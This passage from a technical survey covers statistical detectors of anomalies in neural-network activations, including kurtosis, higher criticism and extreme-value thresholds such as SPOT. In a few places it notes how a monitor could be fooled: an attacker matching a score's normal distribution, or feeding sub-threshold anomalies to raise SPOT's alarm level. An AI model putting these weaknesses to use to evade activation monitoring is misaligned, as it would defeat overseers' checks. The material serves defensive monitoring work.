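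The mixture formula shows one limit of this result for a single variable, where outliers that all shift by the same amount raise kurtosis only if they make up less than 21.1% of the data. The result also assumes that the rest of the data are normal, which is doubtful for many activations and gradients. Das and Sinha report that their test is robust within the elliptically symmetric distributions, some of which have heavy tails. This presumably requires all the observations to share one random scale, which cancels out of the ratio. If each observation is drawn independently from a heavy-tailed distribution, kurtosis rises even without outliers.

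The theorem is also local, meaning it covers only small shifts, so it does not show that kurtosis is the best test for large, rare anomalies. When one value among 10,000 is shifted, even a shift of five standard deviations moves kurtosis by only about one standard error. The theorem compares tests for even smaller shifts, which none of them could detect reliably in such a sample.

### Heavy tails and old outliers

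When the tail index is 4 or less, the sample kurtosis does not converge to a fixed value as the sample grows. For a tail index of 3, it typically grows with the cube root of the sample size, so a sample a thousand times larger has roughly ten times the kurtosis. Below a tail index of 2, it grows in proportion to the sample size. Comparing the kurtosis of a short window with that of a long one would then raise an alarm on data with no anomalies.

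The Gaussian standard error can be badly wrong even when every moment exists. The Laplace distribution has a kurtosis of 6, although its exponential tails are not heavy in the strict sense. For a sample of 10,000 values, 6 is 61 Gaussian standard errors above the Gaussian kurtosis of 3. The actual standard error of the sample kurtosis for Laplace data is about √(1188/n), seven times the Gaussian figure. A user who changed the expected kurtosis from 3 to 6 but kept the Gaussian standard error would still get false alarms far too often.

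The remedy is to set the threshold empirically, by computing kurtosis on many windows of normal data that are the same length as the monitored windows. This accounts for heavy tails and dependence between tokens, provided that the windows represent normal operation. Gao's minimum number of normal cases still applies, with each window counting as one case. Calibration cannot restore the power lost to heavy tails, because the threshold must be above the kurtosis that ordinary extremes produce.

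When kurtosis is calculated over the whole history, one large value can also hide many later ones. If one of 10,000 Gaussian values is 100, the kurtosis is about 2,500. Changing another value to 10 would raise the kurtosis of a clean sample by 19 standard errors, but here it lowers the kurtosis to about 2,476. This happens because the second outlier increases the variance, while its fourth power is negligible compared with the first one's.

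Short windows limit how long an outlier affects kurtosis. They also make a single outlier easier to detect. A value of 6 moves kurtosis by about 2 standard errors among 10,000 values but by about 11 among 100. Kurtosis has a very skewed distribution in windows this short, so the threshold should come from reference data rather than a number of standard errors. Using windows of 100 values instead of 10,000 also produces a hundred times as many windows, each of which can raise a false alarm.

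Computing kurtosis within a window also narrows down when an anomaly occurred. Kurtosis alone cannot do this because it ignores the order of the values, so ten consecutive values of 6 and ten scattered ones give the same result. After an alarm, a user can rank the values by their fourth powers to find the tokens or units responsible, but detecting that the extreme values occurred together requires a different statistic.

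### Kurtosis from the median and MAD

Replacing the mean and standard deviation with the median and MAD stops an outlier from inflating the yardstick that measures it. Sarro and Berihuete (2011), in *Statistical techniques for the detection and analysis of solar explosive events*, used this version to find brief explosions in spectra of the Sun, with an existing algorithm called PCOut. The algorithm first finds the principal components of the data, which are the directions of greatest variance. For each component it computes

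weight = | average of ((z − median) / (1.4826 × MAD))⁴ − 3 |

Because the weight is an absolute value, it is large when kurtosis is either well above or well below the Gaussian value. The algorithm then measures each observation's distance from the centre, giving more influence to components with large weights, so nearly Gaussian directions count for little. A second pass drops the weights to catch observations that are slightly unusual in many components, and the final score combines the results of both passes.

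This works well when the anomaly's signature is unknown, since it covers both concentrated and diffuse anomalies. But Sarro and Berihuete kept only enough components to explain 99% of the variance, so an anomaly confined to a low-variance direction could be discarded before the search began. They also had to move several cutoffs further into the tail than the algorithm's designers recommended, because explosions were so rare. Neural activations would also require subtracting each component's reference kurtosis instead of 3, or healthy heavy-tailed directions would get the largest weights.

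The name "robust kurtosis" can be misleading, because only the measures of center and scale, the median and MAD, are robust to outliers. In the sample with one value of 100, ordinary kurtosis is about 2,500 and robust kurtosis is about 10,000. This sensitivity is useful for detection, but an outlier keeps the result high until it leaves the window. A measure built entirely from quantiles would avoid that problem but would miss a single extreme value among 10,000.

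### Kurtosis as a guide for other detectors

Kurtosis also affects detectors that don't compute it, many of which score an observation by its distance from the centre or from its neighbours. These distances become nearly equal when there are many units. If d units are independent with the same variance and kurtosis κ, the squared distance from the mean has a relative spread of √((κ − 1)/d). For 4,096 units, that is 2.2% when κ is 3 and 8.4% when κ is 30. When κ is 1, its minimum, all observations are equally far from the centre, so this distance cannot identify outliers.

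Angiulli (2019), in *CFOF*, proved that common distance-based and density-based scores bunch together in this way as the number of dimensions grows, though more slowly when the kurtosis is higher. He proposed a score that does not bunch together, which measures how large a neighbourhood must be before a point counts as a near neighbour of a given share of the data. When the data contain several clusters, this score flags outliers in each in proportion to the cluster's size and kurtosis. If computer code and ordinary prose formed separate clusters of activations, the one with higher kurtosis would receive a larger share of the flags than its share of the data.

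Livernoche, Zan and Rabbany (2026), in *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection*, use kurtosis to tune a detector called K-DSM. They add Gaussian noise to normal data and train a neural network to predict the noise. The network thereby learns which way the data become denser and how steeply, and the size of its prediction for a new observation is the anomaly score. With too little noise, the network never sees the sparse regions where anomalies lie. With too much, it loses the detail that separates them from normal data. K-DSM therefore sets the noise for each feature (each column of the table) according to its kurtosis κ:

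noise = 0.5 × (1 + 0.33 × (κ − 3)), kept between 0.1 and 2

A Gaussian feature gets 0.5, a feature with a kurtosis of 6 gets about 1, and every feature above about 12 gets the maximum of 2. Before computing kurtosis, K-DSM rearranges the feature's histogram to put the tallest bar in the middle, with the others descending on both sides. Skewness then has no effect, and a smaller second peak counts as part of the tail. The linear rule follows from an approximation in which the distance to a given tail probability grows in proportion to excess kurtosis, at least for distributions close to Gaussian.

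Livernoche and colleagues tested K-DSM on 57 tabular datasets, training only on normal examples. Their main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises the share of flags that are correct as the detector catches more anomalies. K-DSM scored 0.627, compared with 0.584 when every feature received the same noise and 0.594 for the best rival method. Using K-DSM instead of the same noise for every feature raised AUROC only from 0.813 to 0.823. The effect varied widely between datasets. The F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of anomalies caught, rose from 0.48 to 0.67 on a thyroid dataset but fell from 0.14 to 0.02 on one about wilting trees.

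The gain depended on clean training data. When the training set contained anomalies, K-DSM's AUROC fell to 0.602, slightly below that of the equal-noise version. Livernoche and colleagues added a filter that discards the 20% of each training batch that a slowly updated copy of the network rates most anomalous. With this filter, K-DSM had the highest area under the precision–recall curve of 14 methods, 0.343. They write that filtered K-DSM beat the filtered equal-noise version on every metric, but their results show that its AUROC was lower, 0.701 against 0.710.

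K-DSM was competitive but not the best on two sets of industrial images that a vision model, DINOv3, had converted into lists of numbers. After standardisation, each coordinate was nearly Gaussian, so K-DSM gave almost the same noise to all of them. These numbers are neural activations, which suggests that the units of a healthy network can be close to Gaussian once each is measured against its own baseline. That removes K-DSM's advantage, but it helps a detector that raises an alarm on kurtosis directly, because the kurtosis of normal data then stays near 3. However, one vision model is weak evidence about other networks, and K-DSM's gains varied across image datasets. On the benchmark's version of FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, it raised the F1 score from 0.47 to 0.69.

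## Which statistic finds a faint anomaly of unknown shape

Kurtosis depends on every value in a sample and the maximum on only one, so either can be a much better detector than the other, depending on how an anomaly's effect is spread over the data. Nobody knows that spread in advance, but for some idealised anomalies, statisticians have worked out how faint the anomaly can be before each test fails.

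### Kurtosis and the maximum compared

Jin, Starck and colleagues (2005), in *Cosmological non-Gaussian Signature Detection*, compared the two on a problem in astronomy. In simple theories, the cosmic microwave background (radiation left over from the early universe) is almost perfectly Gaussian. Hypothetical defects called cosmic strings would add a faint non-Gaussian pattern. In their model, each of n independent observations is

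X = √(1 − λ) z + √λ w

where z is Gaussian noise and w is a symmetric signal with tail index α, both with variance 1. Every observation contains some signal, and λ is the signal's share of the variance. They set λ = n^(−r), so a larger r means a fainter signal.

A rough calculation shows when each test works. If the signal has excess kurtosis κ, the mixture has excess kurtosis λ²κ. Divided by its standard error √(24/n), this is κ n^(1/2 − 2r) / √24, which grows with n only if r is below 1/4. For the maximum, the largest of n noise values is about √(2 log n), which grows very slowly. The largest signal value is of order n^(1/α), or n^(1/α − r/2) after multiplying by √λ, so it outgrows the noise only if r is below 2/α.

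The two limits are equal at α = 8. The maximum has the higher limit when the signal's tails are heavier than this, and kurtosis does when they are lighter. For example, if α = 6 and r = 0.3, the limits are 0.25 for kurtosis and 0.33 for the maximum, so only the maximum detects the signal. If α = 12 and r = 0.2, the maximum's limit drops to 0.17, so only kurtosis detects the signal. No test can detect a signal whose r is above both limits, not even the likelihood ratio test, which uses the exact values of λ and the distribution of w.

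These limits describe very large samples. With α = 6 and r = 0.3, the largest signal value grows only as n^(1/60). If the formulas are taken literally, it overtakes the largest noise value at about 10^76 observations. With α = 12 and r = 0.2, a signal with κ = 5 raises kurtosis by three standard errors at about 48,000 observations. A Student t signal with 12 degrees of freedom has a κ of only 0.75 and needs about 8 trillion observations for the same increase.

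Jin and colleagues then tested the theory on simulated string maps, using 59,536 wavelet coefficients, which describe the fine detail in a map. From the 50 largest, they estimated a tail index of 6.1, with a standard error of 0.9. When they went from a sixteenth of the data to the full set, the average eighth power of the coefficients more than doubled, while the average fourth power rose by only 8%. Both results suggest that the signal has about six finite moments, in which case the maximum should in theory be the better test statistic.

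Yet kurtosis did slightly better in simulations, with 500 run at each of many values of λ. In a larger experiment with 11 sets of coefficients, kurtosis detected a fainter signal than the maximum did in seven sets and tied with it in four. All four ties were within four steps of the bottom of the λ grid, so the grid may have been too coarse to separate the tests. When the effect of moving galaxy clusters replaced the strings, the maximum missed the signal in four of the six sets where kurtosis found it.

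The theory was misleading here because it treats κ as a constant that becomes negligible as n grows. In these data κ was 27, or about n^0.3. At this sample size, the theory predicts that only the maximum works for λ between about 0.028 and 0.064. But at λ = 0.05, the signal raises kurtosis by 3.4 standard errors, while the largest signal value contributes only 3.9, less than the 4.4 or so that noise alone usually reaches. Jin and colleagues' version of this comparison omits the factor √24, which makes kurtosis look better than it should, but restoring the factor does not change the result. A single token in a layer of 4,096 units gives an even smaller sample, so simulations at the actual sample size are a better guide than the theory's large-n limits.

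### Higher criticism

Both tests can fail when an anomaly affects only a small share of the values, each too slightly to stand out. Higher criticism instead looks for an excess of moderately unusual values. John Tukey introduced the idea with a story about a researcher who runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance alone.

Tukey's check used one significance level. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, extended it to all levels at once:

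1. Convert each value to a p-value, the probability that a value from the reference distribution would be at least as large.
2. Sort the n p-values from smallest, p(1), to largest, p(n).
3. For each i up to n/2, compute √n (i/n − p(i)) / √(p(i) (1 − p(i))).
4. Take the largest result, ignoring any p-value of 1/n or less.

The formula gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the number of p-values at or below p(i), which is i, and the number expected by chance. If 25 of 10,000 p-values are below 0.001, where 10 are expected by chance, the result is 4.7.

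Ignoring the very smallest p-values matters because they give the statistic a heavy tail of its own. On normal data, the term for the smallest p-value exceeds a large number t with probability about 1/t², a power law with a tail index of 2. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) reports simulations with 5,000 values in which a false-alarm rate of 0.1% required a threshold of 30.4 with these p-values included, but only 5.0 without them.

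### Rare and weak anomalies

Donoho and Jin's 2004 model has n independent Gaussian values, of which a fraction ε have a mean of μ instead of zero. They write ε = n^(−β), with β between 1/2 and 1, and μ = √(2s log n), with s between 0 and 1. A larger β makes the anomaly rarer and a larger s makes it stronger. As n grows, detection becomes certain if s is above

- β − 1/2, for β up to 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β above 3/4

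Below this boundary, every test does no better than chance. Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above it and does not require knowing β or s. The maximum succeeds only when s is above (1 − √(1 − β))² for every β, so it is as good as higher criticism for very rare anomalies but worse for more common ones. The same is true of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for picking out individual significant results. *Detectability of nonparametric signals* (Ditzhaus and Janssen, 2017) proved that higher criticism is also optimal for a much wider range of signal shapes. Exactly on the boundary, higher criticism has no power, but the likelihood ratio test still has some.

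Finding out which values are anomalous is much harder. About n^(1 − s) ordinary values exceed μ by chance, up to slowly varying factors, and there are n^(1 − β) anomalous ones. The anomalous values outnumber the ordinary ones at that height only if s is greater than β. Between the detection boundary and s = β, one can tell that a sample contains an anomaly but cannot reliably locate it. For a million values, the formulas give these minimum shifts, in standard deviations:

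| Anomalous values | Detect with higher criticism | Detect with the maximum | Locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251 (β = 0.6) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 32 (β = 0.75) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 4 (β = 0.9) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

The detection figures are optimistic even for a sample of this size. If 251 values shift by 1.7, the excess count is only about 0.6 standard deviations at the best significance level. Reliable detection requires a shift of about 3.

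One of Donoho and Jin's simulations had a million values, of which 1,000 had a mean of 2.04. About 20,700 ordinary values exceed 2.04, and the anomaly adds about 480 more, an excess of 3.4 standard deviations. Above 4.07, twice that mean, there are about 24 ordinary values and 21 anomalous ones, an excess of 4.4 standard deviations. The excess is largest, in standard deviations, above about 3.5. At a 5% false-alarm rate, higher criticism would detect this anomaly about nine times in ten and the maximum about four times in ten. But someone who investigated every value above 4.07 would find that about half were ordinary and would miss 979 of the 1,000 anomalous ones. If the values were activations, higher criticism would show that something was wrong in a layer without showing which units to inspect.

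### Small changes in many values

Kurtosis does better when an anomaly slightly widens the distribution of many values. Suppose that 20% of 10,000 Gaussian values have a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1. The kurtosis is

3 (0.8 + 0.2 × 1.3⁴) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 1.3²)² = 3.176

This kurtosis is 3.6 standard errors above the Gaussian value of 3. When the sample is standardised by its own standard deviation, its largest value is typically about 4.4, and about one clean sample in ten has a larger maximum. At a 5% false-alarm rate, kurtosis detects the anomaly about 93% of the time and the maximum about 31%. Higher criticism is also weak here, because the expected excess is at most 2.3 standard deviations at any significance level, below the alarm threshold of about 3.2.

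This advantage depends on the normal scale being unknown. If the normal standard deviation is known to be 1, the variance is 13.8% too high, which is 9.8 standard errors, and higher criticism also scores above 7. A detector with a reliable baseline for each unit should therefore test the variance. Kurtosis is useful when the overall scale drifts for harmless reasons, as it may during training.

*The Sparse Variance Contamination Model* (Arias-Castro and Huang, 2018) covers changes in spread more generally. When the spread of many values changes slightly, the variance test and higher criticism are both optimal, and a test based on extremes has no power. When the spread of a few values increases substantially, extremes and higher criticism are optimal, and the variance test fails. Higher criticism is also optimal when a few values have almost no spread, as when some units get stuck near their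 usual output, but it must be a two-sided version that also counts values unusually close to the centre.

### Heavy-tailed and dependent data

The limits for kurtosis and the maximum, the rare-and-weak boundary, and Arias-Castro and Huang's results all assume a Gaussian reference and independent observations. Activations and gradients often violate both assumptions.

Using a Gaussian reference for heavy-tailed data causes false alarms. Suppose 4,096 healthy units follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, and a user standardises them and computes Gaussian p-values. About 32 units will have p-values below 1 in 4,096, compared with one expected for Gaussian data. The higher criticism statistic is then about 31, far above the threshold of 5.

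With the correct reference distribution, the false alarms disappear but the anomaly is harder to find. Arias-Castro and Ying (2018), in *Detection of Sparse Mixtures*, proved that higher criticism is no longer optimal for power-law data. It counts everything above a threshold, and in a heavy tail many ordinary values lie far beyond the anomalous ones. A scan statistic is optimal because it looks for an excess count in every interval, including intervals that exclude those distant values. Their conditions imply that, to detect the anomaly, a threshold count needs a shift that grows faster than n^((2β − 1)/α), while an interval count needs one that grows only faster than n^((2β − 1)/(α + 1)).

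For example, suppose that 50 of a million values from that t distribution shift upwards by 20. A single value of 20 would be conclusive in Gaussian data, but this distribution produces many ordinary values that large. Above 18, there are about 47 anomalous values and 187 ordinary ones, an excess of 3.4 standard deviations. Between 18.5 and 21.5, there are about 38 anomalous values and 62 ordinary ones, an excess of 4.9 standard deviations. Searching over all intervals requires a higher threshold, which cancels part of this gain. The interval count also works only if the anomalous values shift by similar amounts.

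The safest way to get p-values is to compute each unit's p-value from its own reference data. With m reference values, the smallest possible p-value is about 1/(m + 1), so testing 4,096 units requires several thousand reference values per unit.

The p-value of a higher criticism score can depend heavily on the reference distribution. In their 2015 review, Donoho and Jin compared gene activity in two types of leukaemia and got a score of 6.1. If the scores for individual genes were independent and Gaussian, the p-value would be about 0.00005. When they shuffled the patients and recomputed the score 1,000 times, the p-value was about 0.01, or 200 times larger. They shuffled the patients separately for each gene, which also removed any correlation between genes, so even 0.01 may be too small.

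Correlation between units makes counts more variable. If every pair of 4,096 Gaussian units has a correlation of just 0.01, the number of units above two standard deviations has a standard deviation about 2.5 times as large as it would if the units were independent. An excess that looks like five standard deviations under independence is then only two. *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence* (2008) reports that short-range dependence changes higher criticism little, but strong dependence can change it dramatically, so that it needs a different threshold.

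Correlated noise can also make an anomaly easier to find. If the noise were identical in every unit, subtracting it would expose the anomaly. *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (2009) develops a version of higher criticism that uses the correlations, which the standard version ignores. Applying it to activations would require estimating the correlations between thousands of units.

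Qiu (2025), in *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation*, describes how higher criticism behaves under dependence as largely an open question and derives thresholds for some cases. One result covers averages of repeated observations, with each average divided by its estimated standard error. It allows heavy tails as long as a moment of order slightly above two is finite, but the test must skip the larger p-values. A user could apply this result to each unit's activations averaged over many tokens, although averaging would dilute a brief burst. Qiu also assumes that dependence fades with distance along a sequence. That may suit successive tokens, but the units in a layer have no natural order.

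### The cost of running several tests

Since each statistic is best for a different kind of anomaly, Jin and colleagues recommend using several. Each added test raises the chance of a false alarm, so a user who runs k tests can apply the Bonferroni correction, which keeps the total false-alarm rate to at most a by running each test at a rate of a/k.

Combining several statistics often loses little power. In the example where 20% of the values have a standard deviation of 1.3, using kurtosis, the maximum and higher criticism together, with a total false-alarm rate of 5%, lowers the power of kurtosis from about 93% to 87%. The combination would detect many anomalies that kurtosis alone would miss.

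At very low false-alarm rates, how much the threshold must rise to reduce the rate further depends on the tail of the score. Going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30,000 raises the threshold by only 7% for a Gaussian score, from 3.72 to 3.99. The threshold rises by 44% for a score with a tail index of 3, and by 73% for higher criticism with the smallest p-values included. Certifying the lower rate also takes three times as many normal cases, according to Gao's formula.

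With this correction, the total false-alarm rate reaches a only if the tests never raise false alarms on the same data. Kurtosis, the maximum and higher criticism all respond to large values, so their false alarms overlap. To account for this overlap, a user can treat the smallest of the three p-values as a single score and set its threshold on reference data. The user must choose the tests beforehand, because adding tests until one raises an alarm would invalidate the false-alarm rate.

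### Anomalies that no score detects

Adding tests cannot cover every possible anomaly. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any fixed score, extending a 2021 result by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath. Let P be the distribution of normal data. Suppose the score does not fully determine the data over some range of scores that occurs with positive probability. Then there are two other distributions, Q₁ and Q₂, that differ from P and from each other but give the score the same distribution as P does.

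The proof constructs them. For each score t in that range, divide the data points with that score into two groups, A and B, that both have positive probability. Let a be the probability of A given t, and choose a number c between 0 and 1. To draw from Q₁, first draw a score exactly as P would. Then draw a data point with that score, but give group A the probability

ca / (ca + 1 − a)

instead of a, and leave the proportions within each group unchanged. This is less than a, so Q₁ produces points in A less often than P does. Q₂ reduces the probability of B in the same way, so it produces points in A more often than P. The three distributions are therefore different. But the first step is the same for all of them, so the score has the same distribution in each. An alarm that depends only on the score must then fire equally often, which makes its power equal to its false-alarm rate.

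A simple example is a fault that sorts each token's activations into ascending order. Kurtosis, the maximum and higher criticism will be unchanged if the detector uses one pooled reference for all units, because none of them then depends on the order of the values.

Jaziri and colleagues use the result to argue for several statistics instead of one, and their method does distinguish kinds of anomaly that a single score confuses. But the proof applies equally to a list of ten scores, unless together they determine the data completely. Extra scores shrink the set of undetectable anomalies without eliminating it. The anomalies in the proof are also rather artificial, since they consist entirely of data that normal operation can produce, in different proportions. An accidental fault is unlikely to match a score's normal distribution exactly, but an attacker who knows the score could try to match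 it.

Learning a detector from normal examples has a related limit. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that no method can learn to detect every kind of anomaly if normal and anomalous data may overlap, whether success is measured by error rate or by AUROC. Garov and Chaudhuri showed that ruling out overlap does not by itself make detection learnable, and they identified further assumptions that do.

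| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable? | Is there a fixed bound on the data needed? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | – |
| A minimum gap between normal and anomalous data | Yes | Only if the normal region has a limited size |
| A smooth probability density, with a known limit on its roughness, for either the normal or the anomalous data | Yes | Only if the normal region has a limited size |
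| A convex normal region (one without dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions | – |
| A convex normal region in which the data have a density | Yes | No, even if the region has a limited size |

These assumptions are all hard to check for activations. A minimum gap is plausible for a gross hardware fault but much less plausible for a planted behaviour that resembles ordinary text. Fang and colleagues also found that, without overlap, detectors built from fully connected networks can learn the task if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Activations stored as 16-bit numbers technically meet this condition, but 4,096 of them have 2^65,536 possible combinations of values, so the theorem offers no practical guarantee.

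## Setting alarm thresholds with heavy-tailed models

A detector of rare anomalies needs a very strict alarm threshold. Suppose an operator can tolerate one false alarm per million outputs and has 100,000 reference scores. The expected number of those scores above the right threshold is only 0.1, so the operator can't locate the threshold from the data alone. Certifying that false-alarm rate from scores alone would take about 3 million independent cases, by Gao's formula.

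The alternative is to assume that the tail keeps a regular shape beyond the data and to extrapolate. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, Dutch statisticians did this to find a dike height that the sea would almost never exceed.

### Two limit theorems

Extreme value theory justifies the extrapolation with two theorems. One concerns block maxima. Divide independent observations into blocks of n and keep the largest value in each. As n grows, the distribution of these maxima, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches

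P(maximum ≤ x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

The other theorem concerns excesses, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold t. It states that they approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X − t > x, given X > t) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ is a scale parameter, and ξ is the shape parameter from the formula for maxima. When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes exp(−x/σ). Engelke and colleagues note that a large majority of well-known distributions satisfy the theorem's condition, regardless of their shape outside the tail.

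Three examples show how the tail of a distribution determines the sign of ξ. For a power law with tail index α, the probability that a value exceeds t + x, given that it exceeds t, is (1 + x/t)^(−α), which is exactly a generalised Pareto tail with ξ = 1/α and σ = t/α. A Gaussian tail above a high t falls roughly as exp(−tx), so ξ is zero. If X is uniform between 0 and 1, its excesses over t are uniform between 0 and 1 − t, so ξ = −1. Whenever ξ is negative, no value can exceed t − σ/ξ.

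### How much depends on ξ

Suppose that N_t of N reference scores exceed t. The probability that a new normal score exceeds some higher level is then about N_t/N times the generalised Pareto probability. Setting this product equal to the desired false-alarm rate q and solving gives the alarm level:

alarm level = t + (σ/ξ) [(qN/N_t)^(−ξ) − 1]

For ξ = 0 the formula becomes t + σ log(N_t/(qN)). The table gives the distance from t to the alarm level when σ = 1 and 2,000 of 100,000 scores exceed t.

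| ξ | q = 1 in 100,000 | q = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| 0 | 7.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 11.4 | 16.9 |
| 0.3 | 29.3 | 61.7 |

Underestimating ξ causes too many false alarms, and overestimating it causes missed anomalies. If ξ is 0.3 but the user assumes 0.1, an alarm meant to fire on one in a million normal scores will fire on about 1 in 20,000, which is 49 times too often. If ξ is 0 but the user assumes 0.3, the detector will miss anomalies up to 61.7 above t, when an alarm threshold 9.9 above t would have been enough.

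Sampling error makes the alarm level uncertain even when the model is exactly right. The maximum likelihood estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√N_t, or 0.025 for ξ = 0.1 and 2,000 independent excesses. Together with the error in σ, this gives the alarm level of 16.9 a standard error of about 2.1. If the estimated level is off by up to two standard errors, the actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 4 million. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) therefore describes such a threshold as a fitted operating point, not a certified guarantee.

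### Estimating ξ and choosing t

Maximum likelihood chooses the ξ and σ that make the observed excesses Y most probable, by maximising

−N_t log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) × (sum of log(1 + ξY/σ))

The maximum-likelihood values of ξ and σ have no closed formula, but Grimshaw's method reduces the search from two unknowns to one, the ratio ξ/σ. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017) use this method in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*. The reduced equation can have several solutions, so they start the search from about ten points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

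The Hill estimator is a simpler method that averages log(X/t) over the observations above t. For an exact power law, its expected value is ξ. But the result is always positive, so it cannot indicate a light or bounded tail. For Gaussian data with t at the 98% quantile, it gives about 0.16 instead of the correct value of 0. This error would put the one-in-a-million alarm level at 9.6 standard deviations above the mean instead of 4.75.

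A low t biases the fit because the excesses include ordinary values that don't follow the limiting distribution, while a high t increases the variance because few excesses remain. With unlimited Gaussian data, the only error is bias. Setting t at the 98% quantile and matching ξ and σ to the mean and variance of the excesses then gives ξ = −0.11 and an alarm level of 4.54, which the data exceed 2.8 times in a million instead of the intended once. Moving t to the 99.9% quantile reduces the bias, but in a finite sample it leaves a twentieth as many excesses, so the standard error of ξ is about 4.5 times larger.

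No rule reliably finds the best compromise. Siffer and colleagues use the top 2% of observations, and *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) suggests that the top 1% is often reasonable. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) guarantees that a suitable number of excesses exists, but notes that choosing that number in practice is not straightforward.

Bounded scores also make ξ harder to estimate. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* argues that a network's absolute error typically has a finite upper limit, so ξ should be negative. Standard estimators often return zero or a positive value instead, so the paper develops an estimator for this case. A detector that uses a probability as its score has the same problem, since a probability can't exceed 1. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) lists three sources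 of false findings about tails: bounded scores, small samples and "threshold-fishing" (trying values of t until one gives an interesting result). In its experiments, each would have produced a publishable false positive.

### SPOT and its version for drifting data

Siffer and colleagues turned the threshold formula into a streaming algorithm called SPOT. The user chooses q, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

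1. Take about 1,000 initial observations, set t at their 98% quantile, fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses and compute the alarm level.
2. If a new observation exceeds the alarm level, raise an alarm and leave the observation out of the fit.
3. If it lies between t and the alarm level, add its excess to the stored ones, increase both N and N_t by one, refit the distribution and recompute the alarm level.
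4. If it is at or below t, increase N by one and change nothing else.

The threshold t stays fixed. With 1,000 initial observations, the first fit uses only 20 excesses, which gives ξ a standard error of about 0.22. The early alarm levels are therefore very uncertain when q is small.

Leaving observations that trigger alarms out of the fit stops a large anomaly from raising the alarm level. But it also removes the largest normal values, which makes the tail look lighter than it is and lowers the alarm level. If 2% of observations are above t, this removes the top 5% of normal excesses at q = 0.001, but only the top 0.05% at q = 0.00001. Anomalies just below the alarm level still enter the fit, so an attacker could use them to raise the level gradually.

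Siffer and colleagues tested SPOT on 15,000 Gaussian values at q = 0.001, repeating the test 100 times for each of several initial batch sizes. As data accumulated, the average error in the alarm level shrank and the initial batch size stopped affecting it. However, 15,000 values contain only about 15 exceedances at that rate, so the test involved little extrapolation. On network traffic with q = 0.0001, SPOT detected 86% of malicious flows with a false-positive rate just under 4%. That false-positive rate is not comparable to q, because q applies to 50-millisecond windows and the false-positive rate applies to the individual flows in them.

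SPOT assumes that the distribution of normal data never changes. The drift-adjusted version, DSPOT, subtracts the average of the last d normal observations from each new one and applies SPOT to the differences. This average excludes observations that raise alarms. A sudden jump above the alarm level would therefore stop the average from updating, and DSPOT would raise an alarm at every step until the data fell back below that level.

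DSPOT also keeps every excess it stores. In magnetic field measurements from a satellite, the peaks were mostly upward for the first 8,000 minutes and mostly downward afterwards, but the upper alarm level stayed high because the old peaks remained in the fit. Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the most recent peaks.

An average SPOT step took 351 microseconds on a laptop. At that speed, running a separate SPOT on each of Llama-3-8B's 131,072 layer outputs would take about 46 seconds per token. Refitting only at fixed intervals, which Siffer and colleagues also suggest, would save most of this time, since comparing a score with a stored threshold is almost instant.

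### Extreme values as scores for neural networks

An anomaly score can also be computed directly from extreme values. In *XOOD*, Berglind, Das and colleagues (2022) recorded the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer of an image classifier. They transformed these extremes to make their distributions more symmetric, then measured how far each image's extremes lay from the training average, allowing for correlations between layers. The method does not fit an extreme value distribution, although its full name describes it as "extreme value based" detection.

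The method caught 97.2% of images of house numbers at a 5% false-alarm rate when the network had been trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. A baseline that used the classifier's confidence caught 40.2%. But when the network had been trained on the similar CIFAR-100 and the anomalies came from CIFAR-10, the method caught only 1.7%, against 18.9% for the baseline. The method's AUROC in that test was 0.43, which is worse than chance.

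*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) presents SPADE, a method that measures the distance from an input's activations to those of its k-th nearest training example in each class. For each class, SPADE fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest of these distances among the class's own training examples. It uses the largest distances instead of block maxima because fits to block maxima had proved sensitive to the number and size of the blocks. SPADE flags an input as anomalous only if its distance is extreme for every class.

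On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, SPADE had a slightly lower AUROC than plain nearest-neighbour distance on four of five sets of anomalies (78.0% against 79.3% on one) and a slightly higher one on the fifth. Such small differences are unsurprising because, within a class, the fitted probability rises whenever the distance does, so the fit can only change comparisons between classes. Atienza and colleagues suggest that SPADE does worse because each fit uses only one class's data. SPADE was steadier than nearest-neighbour distance when they discarded much of the training set. The main benefit of a fitted tail should be a threshold with a known false-alarm rate, which AUROC does not measure.

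The same distinction between ranking and threshold applies to T-Detect, a detector of machine-written text that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *T-Detect*. An earlier detector, Fast-DetectGPT, compares a text's total log-probability with its expected value and divides the difference by √V, where V is the sum of the variances at each token. T-Detect instead divides by

√(ν/(ν − 2) × V)

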